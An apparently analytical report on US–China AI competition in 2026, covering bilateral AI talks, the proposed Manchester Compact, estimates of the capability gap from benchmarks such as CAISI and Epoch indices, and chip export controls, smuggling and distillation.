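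Amodei's September essay called for pacing and asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking tools to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". One Chinese researcher told the state newspaper Global Times that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. Another pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Both points are fair, but China wants the chips, so it has its own interest in rejecting the plan. In its reply, as reported, the ministry also did not say whether Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did.

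### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that the Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese wanted to complain about American restrictions. Some on the American side thought China had sent too many diplomats and generalists for a serious discussion of frontier AI. Official talks then lapsed for two years. In Geopolitechs' view, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos helped revive them.

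On 26 September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, expected the two sides to share methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

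Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, and Trump said he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

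The dialogue does not commit either government to slow down. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI system built in one country attacked computers in the other without anyone ordering it to.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants a broader agreement. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain would try to get the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to adopt during its presidency in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

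- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This gives Britain something to contribute even though it does not control a leading developer.

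The guardrails don't limit how powerful AI can become or how quickly, so countries could sign the compact and keep racing. They might race more safely, since developers could start reporting incidents and admitting outside experts fairly soon. The first guardrail is much harder to meet. The institute said in its own letter that nobody knows how to ensure that AI does what its developers intend.

Burnham also needs both Washington and Beijing. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

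### Whether anyone could check

Sceptics ask how other countries would know if China broke such an agreement. Journalists, courts or former employees might expose an American company that cheated, but their counterparts in China have much less freedom to do so. Geopolitechs explains that inspections would also be difficult, because inspectors need access to a frontier model's training data, weights and code to check its safety thoroughly. Some Chinese experts fear that foreign inspectors would use that access to spy, so Beijing would probably refuse it.

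Many Chinese observers distrust American promises too. They think Congress or a later president could abandon any agreement, and some think the United States seeks limits on a technology only when its lead is small. Both governments would therefore need a way to check the other's compliance, which would still be difficult.

Some kinds of cooperation need little verification. American experts have suggested that the United States and China work together on safety tests, standards and ways to limit what AI agents are allowed to do, without sharing their models. If the two countries also set up a channel for incident warnings and China withheld one, the United States would be no worse off than without the channel, provided it hadn't come to rely on it.

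MacCarthy proposes checking models when companies distribute them. A neutral body would set standards for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and authorised auditors would test each model against them. Cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face could host only those foreign open models that had passed. Washington could enforce this rule without sending inspectors to China, but the rule would not cover a model that a Chinese laboratory or the Chinese army kept for its own use.

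Triolo points out that the United States has negotiated with China before, on nuclear testing and proliferation. But other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, while a data centre training a model may look like any other. Either government could gain by secretly breaking a promise to develop AI more slowly, and none of these replies shows how to verify compliance.

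## How far ahead are American models?

In spring 2026 Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, described the performance gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. On 1 May CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind.

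The two results differ mainly because Stanford's figure compares how much people like the models' answers, while CAISI's compares how many difficult tasks the models can complete. American models led on both. Their lead was largest on long, hard tasks and on tests whose questions developers had not seen, and it has grown since the summer.

### What the 2.7 per cent measures

Stanford's percentage is a difference between two ratings on Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and pick the better one. Arena turns these votes into a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players from their wins and losses. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, users should prefer its answer with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

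The highest ratings in early 2026 were around 1,500, so a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points. With *d* = 40 the formula gives 0.56, which means users would prefer the American model's answer over the Chinese model's about 56 times in 100.

Expressing the gap as 2.7 per cent means little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent, but users would still prefer the American answer 56 times in 100. The votes are also a poor measure of performance on hard tasks, because many requests are easy enough for both models and few users can check a long proof or program before they vote.

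Other published percentages are just as hard to interpret. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the research programme SPAR, measured the gap in three ways in March and got results from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. A fall within one series is evidence that Chinese models were catching up on the tests it uses, but percentages on different scales can't be compared.

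### Turning scores into months

A gap in months is easier to understand. Testers calculate it by putting all the models on a single scale and finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score.

Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of problems, in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from one set of exam results. Epoch estimates a single capability score for each model, the difficulty of each benchmark, and how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. It chooses these estimates together to match the actual results as closely as possible. A model can be scored without results on every benchmark, and doing well on a hard benchmark counts as stronger evidence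 of ability than doing well on an easy one.

By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. Epoch also found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which suggests that the gap between the two countries narrowed in early 2026.

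Any estimate of the American lead in months is approximate, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely get the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 is therefore eight months behind if matched with GPT-5, but five months behind if matched with Gemini 3 Pro. The margin of error is wider than this difference, since Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

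### DeepSeek V4 Pro: eight months or two?

CAISI calculated its eight-month figure in a similar way. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also used item response theory, but in a simpler form where a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty. It gave each field equal weight.

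The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, close to GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro a little over eight months later, in late April 2026.

The newest American model in the test, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance. That is a much larger lead than the 56 votes in 100 on Arena, although Arena compared other models and asked people a different question.

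The gap varied widely from one benchmark to another, as this selection from CAISI's results shows.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
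| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 39 |

ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench are the two benchmarks whose questions CAISI believes have not leaked into the data that developers train on. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on both. One explanation is that its developers had trained it, deliberately or not, on public questions or close copies of them. Another is that good models now score too close to the maximum on some public tests for the results to separate them. That can't fully explain the difference, because neither model was near the maximum on SWE-Bench Verified and the gap there was still only seven points. PortBench also sets a different kind of problem, rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, and DeepSeek's model may be weaker at that.

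DeepSeek's own results were very different. On the benchmarks it chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

American and Chinese developers both publish flattering results. SPAR compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no statistically significant difference between American and Chinese developers. A bias of that size could make a model look a month or two newer than it is, but could not hide a 34-point gap on PortBench. DeepSeek's two-month figure is therefore probably due more to its choice of benchmarks than to inflated scores.

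yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* also estimates a short lag, 2.2 months, by matching V4 Pro with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on the independent Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis averages benchmark scores using weights it chooses itself and, unlike Epoch, does not separately estimate how hard each benchmark is. Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's best model when it came out, so this match is weaker evidence about the American frontier than CAISI's.

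CAISI's figure better indicates what V4 Pro could do on unfamiliar, difficult problems. The shorter lag may be closer to what a company's staff would notice when using the model for ordinary office work or programming.

### Kimi K3

The argument that the gap had nearly closed was strongest in July 2026. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then the largest known open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, it contains 896 small sub-networks called experts but uses only 16 of them, or an estimated 50 billion parameters, for each word or part of a word.

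Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 59, scored higher (Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026)). Kimi K3 came first on a test of automating business tasks across several applications and second on a private test of long office projects. Its main weakness was a tendency to make up answers, which had worsened since Kimi K2.6.

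Moonshot published results for its Kimi K3 model on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But none of the 35 covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and hardly any tested advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch runs, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old.

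The choice of index mattered as much for Kimi K3 as it had for DeepSeek V4 Pro. scaling01 put it about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch's. Epoch had not yet published an overall score for the model, so scaling01 estimated one from the first few benchmark results. At the time, more than half the weight in the Artificial Analysis index went to short programming problems and to agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, and Kimi K3 was especially good at these. Developers can train models for such tasks directly or through distillation, so progress on them may not carry over to other fields.

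Cybersecurity was one field where Kimi K3 was clearly behind. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. On a separate test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model.

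The testers switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. Customers would normally get less help from those models, so the test compares what each country's developers can build, which is the right comparison for judging who is ahead. The assessment was preliminary and used few benchmarks, but the difference on the simulated network was large. A general index put Kimi K3 within three points of the leader but did not show how far behind it was in cyber capability, on which Anthropic's argument about military power depends heavily.

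All these lags run backwards, from a Chinese model to the date when an American one reached the same level. The gap can also be measured forwards, as the time China will take to reach today's American frontier. On the same trends, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's April 2026 model, Mythos Preview, in about March 2027. That 11-month wait would be more than twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on the same index. The forecast assumes that Chinese progress continues at its recent pace, and its range is about nine to 14 months.

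Governments can use the backward-looking lag to judge what they would lose by relying on today's Chinese models, and the forward-looking lag, which is less certain, to estimate how long they have before China can match a dangerous new capability.

### The gap since the summer

Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) reported that the American lead had fallen from more than a year to less than three months. The firm has since used its index to track the gap through a period of very fast releases, but it often replaces tests that have become too easy. The unchanged DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 in April 2026 and 44 in July because the index had changed. The table therefore shows which scores used the same version of the index as the previous score.

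| 2026 | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap in points | Same version as row above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 60 (GPT-5.5) | 54 (Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro) | 6 | |
| 17 July | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 57 (Kimi K3) | 3 | No |
| September | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra) | 44 (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3) | 9 | No |
| Late October | 58 | 46 | 12 | No |
| 8 December | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 47 (MiniMax-M4) | 18 | Yes |

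The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the September scores come from a post by the same firm, which The Code archived. The only Chinese models in either set are open-weight, so a closed Chinese model may have scored slightly higher.

The gap grew from three points in July to nine in September, and about half of that increase came from a change in the tests. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were three points apart in July. On the September version, the same two models scored 50 and 44, six points apart. The other three points of the September gap came from newer American models.

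The October version made the tests harder again. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says that tests with unpublished questions or answers make up 60 per cent of the index, up from 45 per cent, and that complex agent tasks make up 55 per cent. On a new test of independent scientific research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in four equally weighted groups, covering office work, programming, science and general knowledge.

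The new version of the index probably measures the gap in difficult work better than the July one did. An index needs harder tests once the leading models approach full marks on the old ones, and secret questions are fairer to developers who do not train on benchmarks. A Chinese developer could still complain that the firm changed the tests in favour of what American models do best.

The best evidence that the gap has widened comes from the last two readings, which used the same version. In about six weeks the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took all ten of the highest places. The timing should have favoured China, because a country's lag is usually smallest just after it releases new models. Z.ai had released GLM-5.4 on 2 December, and MiniMax had released M4 the next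 day.

The gap in points can widen even when the lag in time stays the same, because a Chinese developer that remains exactly five months behind will trail by more points when American models improve quickly. In this case the lag almost certainly grew too. The best Chinese model improved by only one point in six weeks, so the American model it matches was several weeks older by the end of that period. On those figures, the lag grew by perhaps a month.

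The total lag is harder to estimate. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Before the autumn, the more demanding measures put Kimi K3 about five months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight. A lag of six to nine months in December would fit those results and the recent trend. Chhabra and Sacks gave the same estimate in the summer, when it looked rather high for Kimi K3. Six to nine months is still well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants by 2028.

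Six weeks is a short period, and the same index showed China catching up quickly five months earlier. One strong Chinese release could narrow the gap again. The December scores support Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that the closest race is between American companies. OpenAI's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62, three points behind Anthropic's and 15 ahead of MiniMax's.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

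Public comparisons leave out unreleased models, and the strongest of these are probably American. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Employees may exaggerate what their own company has built, but people at both companies gave similar accounts.

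Anyone who tested only publicly available models would have dated the arrival of Mythos Preview's abilities three and a half months too late. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026. Selected partners got it on 7 April, and the public could not use a model of about the same ability until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June.

Such delays affect the two kinds of lag differently. A very powerful secret model lengthens the forward-looking lag, because China has further to go to match it, but it does not change when American models passed the level Chinese models have now reached. Estimates of the backward-looking lag are too short only if the older American model was ready long before its release. For example, if OpenAI had finished GPT-5 a month before its release in August 2025, and DeepSeek had released V4 Pro as soon as it was ready, CAISI's estimate of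 eight months should have been nine.

Chinese laboratories may also have better models than the ones they have released, and Beijing has been moving towards keeping the most capable models closed. But the laboratories are less likely to be holding back anything comparable, because they have much less computing power. Huxiu cites an estimate that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about five times as much as ByteDance's main AI team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. American companies also tend to spend longer on safety tests before a release, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month to the true lead.

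A hospital choosing a supplier can't buy unreleased models, so they make no difference to its choice. They matter more for future progress, because developers use their own models to build the next ones. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's model-development tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Early access is also valuable in cybersecurity. So for research and cybersecurity, the American lead is probably longer than the six to nine months estimated from public models, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

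## Do export controls and limits on copying preserve the lead?

The United States is much further ahead in chips than in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China. Yet the best public Chinese models are only six to nine months behind. Supporters of export controls say China stays this close by getting round them, while critics say Chinese developers have learned to manage with less compute.

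### Who has the compute

Epoch tracks AI chips mainly through customs records, which show where most advanced chips go because factories in Taiwan package nearly all of them. It adds the chips that China makes itself, then converts each chip into computing power. According to Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the compute, because many of its chips are weak. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

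Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Parrack estimates how much AI each country could run for research, business or its armed forces, whereas Epoch's shares describe where the chips are. The two estimates are close enough that choosing between them changes little.

A white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, credits China with 39 per cent of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States with 31 per cent, as cited in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025). An earlier edition had China at 52 per cent and the United States at 19, according to The Hindu, so China's lead was shrinking quickly even by the academy's own count.

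The academy calculates China's total computing power from counts of servers rather than individual chips. Its *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index (2022)*, translated by CSET, records that China shipped 19.6 million general-purpose servers and 500,000 AI servers in six years. "Intelligent compute" is one part of the total. A server count is of little use for measuring AI capacity until it is converted into operations per second, and the result depends on the precision of the operations, because a typical AI chip does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

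Another official Chinese figure makes the 39 per cent hard to believe today. China Daily's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) reports that the head of the National Data Administration said in August 2025 that China had 780,000 petaflops of intelligent computing capacity, the second most in the world. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If he meant 16-bit operations, China had the equivalent of about 780,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that Epoch uses as its unit. That total is plausible for China, but if it were 39 per cent of the world's compute, the world would have had only 2 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia alone sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. The academy probably missed a great many American chips.

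### What Washington and Beijing allow

The US Commerce Department sets technical limits on chips and requires a licence to sell China anything above them. Nvidia twice designed a chip for China that complied with the limits, and both times Washington later restricted that chip too.

| Date | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts advanced AI chips | Nvidia sells China the H800, designed to comply |
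| October 2023 | Washington tightens the limits | Nvidia sells China the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Washington restricts high-bandwidth memory | Chinese firms draw on a stockpile of over 10 million stacks |
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20 | Smuggling becomes more profitable |
| July 2025 | Washington allows H20 sales again | Beijing restricts imports of the chip |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to H200 sales | Very few H200s reach China before August 2026 |
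| August 2026 | Beijing approves H200 imports case by case | ByteDance and Tencent get the first deliveries |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping to China | Nvidia leaves Chinese data centres out of its sales forecast |

In early December 2026 Nvidia could still legally sell China the H200, the best chip in its older Hopper line, but not its newer Blackwell chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip Washington has approved for China. Each sale needs a licence, and the US government takes 25 per cent of the revenue. According to the Institute for Progress, officials must refuse a licence if the order would divert chips from American customers.

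That condition did not stop many applications. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the department approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

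But the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Deliveries began after Beijing started issuing import licences. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

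Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the following quarter and then stopped, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Even at $20,000 each, that would be 120,000 chips, about a seventh of the number Washington had approved. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

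So for much of 2026, Beijing seems to have done more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. If all 879,000 chips had arrived, and each had been about as fast as an H100, they would have given China as much compute as Huawei's entire output for the year.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much compute.

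Memory is the tightest limit. An AI chip sits idle if its memory cannot supply data fast enough, and Chinese firms have only begun to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while 750,000 will use a slower kind. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or obtained through smugglers. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

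The other limit is fabrication. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. Huawei can compensate by making chips larger or joining several together, but larger chips are more likely to contain defects, and packages with more parts can fail in more ways.

Epoch forecasts that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and get 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Epoch expects the memory gap to fall to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, but the gap in computing per gigabyte to grow to nine times as Nvidia's chips improve. Huawei would still produce only about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. Under very optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei might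 make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still under a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

These figures compare arithmetic speed. The speed of generating a long answer often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, and by that measure Huawei would reach about 3 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028. Huawei links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in a product due in late 2026, but its software probably makes the real gap wider than the difference in arithmetic speed. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

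Huawei is still growing quickly inside China. It expects AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper, after Nvidia's official exports stopped. The controls have brought Huawei customers, but it lacks the memory and chipmaking machines to supply them all.

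China's greatest advantage is electricity. TIME notes that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010. Cheap and plentiful power makes it easier to run many inefficient chips instead of a few good ones, but it doesn't help a company that has no chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If China found a large new supply of chips, it could probably power them sooner than the United States could.

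### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the best estimate of smuggling, puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's compute. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's compute would have been smuggled.

Epoch estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the chips alleged in indictments and news investigations, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, half of them in the Supermicro case. Few of these allegations have been tested in court, so Epoch discounted them for errors and for chips that never arrived. It then assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade, which gave a total of roughly 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000.

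The two results agree fairly well, but both rest on guesses about undetected trade. The total is not much larger than the known cases if investigators catch 80 per cent of diverted chips, but several times larger if they catch 10 per cent.

Trade statistics offer a partial check on estimates of chip smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, so Chinese importers had less reason to hide them. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these servers may be the ones in that case, but smuggling on that scale through one country makes the lowest estimates of total smuggling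 less likely.

If Epoch's 10 per cent share for China includes smuggled chips, the American advantage without them would have been about eleven to one instead of seven to one. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stricter controls could achieve the same eleven-to-one ratio.

### Rented chips

Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out American chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. This use was generally legal until the Commerce Department restricted it in November 2026.

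The amount of compute Chinese companies use abroad is harder to estimate, because customs records show where chips went but not who uses them. If ByteDance and Tencent each bought all the H200s their licences allow and kept most of them abroad, they would have well over 100,000 good chips there, compared with a Chinese total of around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By Epoch's figures, about 18 per cent of the world's compute is outside both the United States and China. If Chinese companies rented a quarter of that, the American advantage over what China could use would fall from seven to one to about five to one. American companies use much of the same foreign compute, and counting it would push the ratio back up.

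Washington can close this route more easily than it can stop smuggling, because it can cut off supply to a Malaysian data centre operator that wants more American chips next year, but has no control over a chip that has already reached Shenzhen. Enforcement would still require cloud companies to find out who their customers really are, since a Chinese developer could rent through a subsidiary or a reseller.

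### Copied outputs

American developers have published evidence that distillation is common, but less evidence that it explains China's progress. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have condemned the practice. Besides its count of closed accounts, Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that laboratories use distillation to avoid building their own supply of training data. It also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend.

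On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Until then, the accusation had come mainly from competitors. Distillation is not itself illegal, and developers everywhere use it, often on their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, so the companies may have breached a contract even if they broke no law.

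Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The number of accounts that Anthropic closes shows how hard people are trying to collect answers, but it cannot settle this dispute, because a developer may learn far more from a thousand well-chosen answers than from a million ordinary ones. Chhabra estimates that distillation is worth six to nine months of progress, but he did not show how he reached that figure.

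Anthropic also points out that distillation needs compute, because the Chinese developer still has to train a model on the answers. Tighter chip controls might therefore reduce copying. The effect would be smallest for small models, which take little compute to train.

### Two readings of the same gap

Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and thinks that without them China could have built AI as good as America's or better. There is evidence for at least the weaker claim that the chip shortage hurts Chinese developers. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that Western hardware still served most of DeepSeek's output. Chinese buyers also pay smugglers perhaps one and a half to two times the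 normal price, which they would be unlikely to do if better programming could replace the chips cheaply.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues the opposite, that Chinese laboratories are "adapting around hardware constraints rather than being inhibited by them". Its main example is DeepSeek, which built a strong, cheap model by managing memory better and training on synthetic data, which AI models generate.

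DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, so the models are not evidence of what a laboratory can do under the later, stricter rules. If American models generated some of the synthetic data, part of DeepSeek's efficiency came from distilling them.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, examined whether the Chinese AI field as a whole responded to the controls. They counted how often programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, copied language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for Chinese projects and 0.012 for American ones. Chinese researchers also shifted after 2022 towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and adapting them by changing only a few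 parameters.

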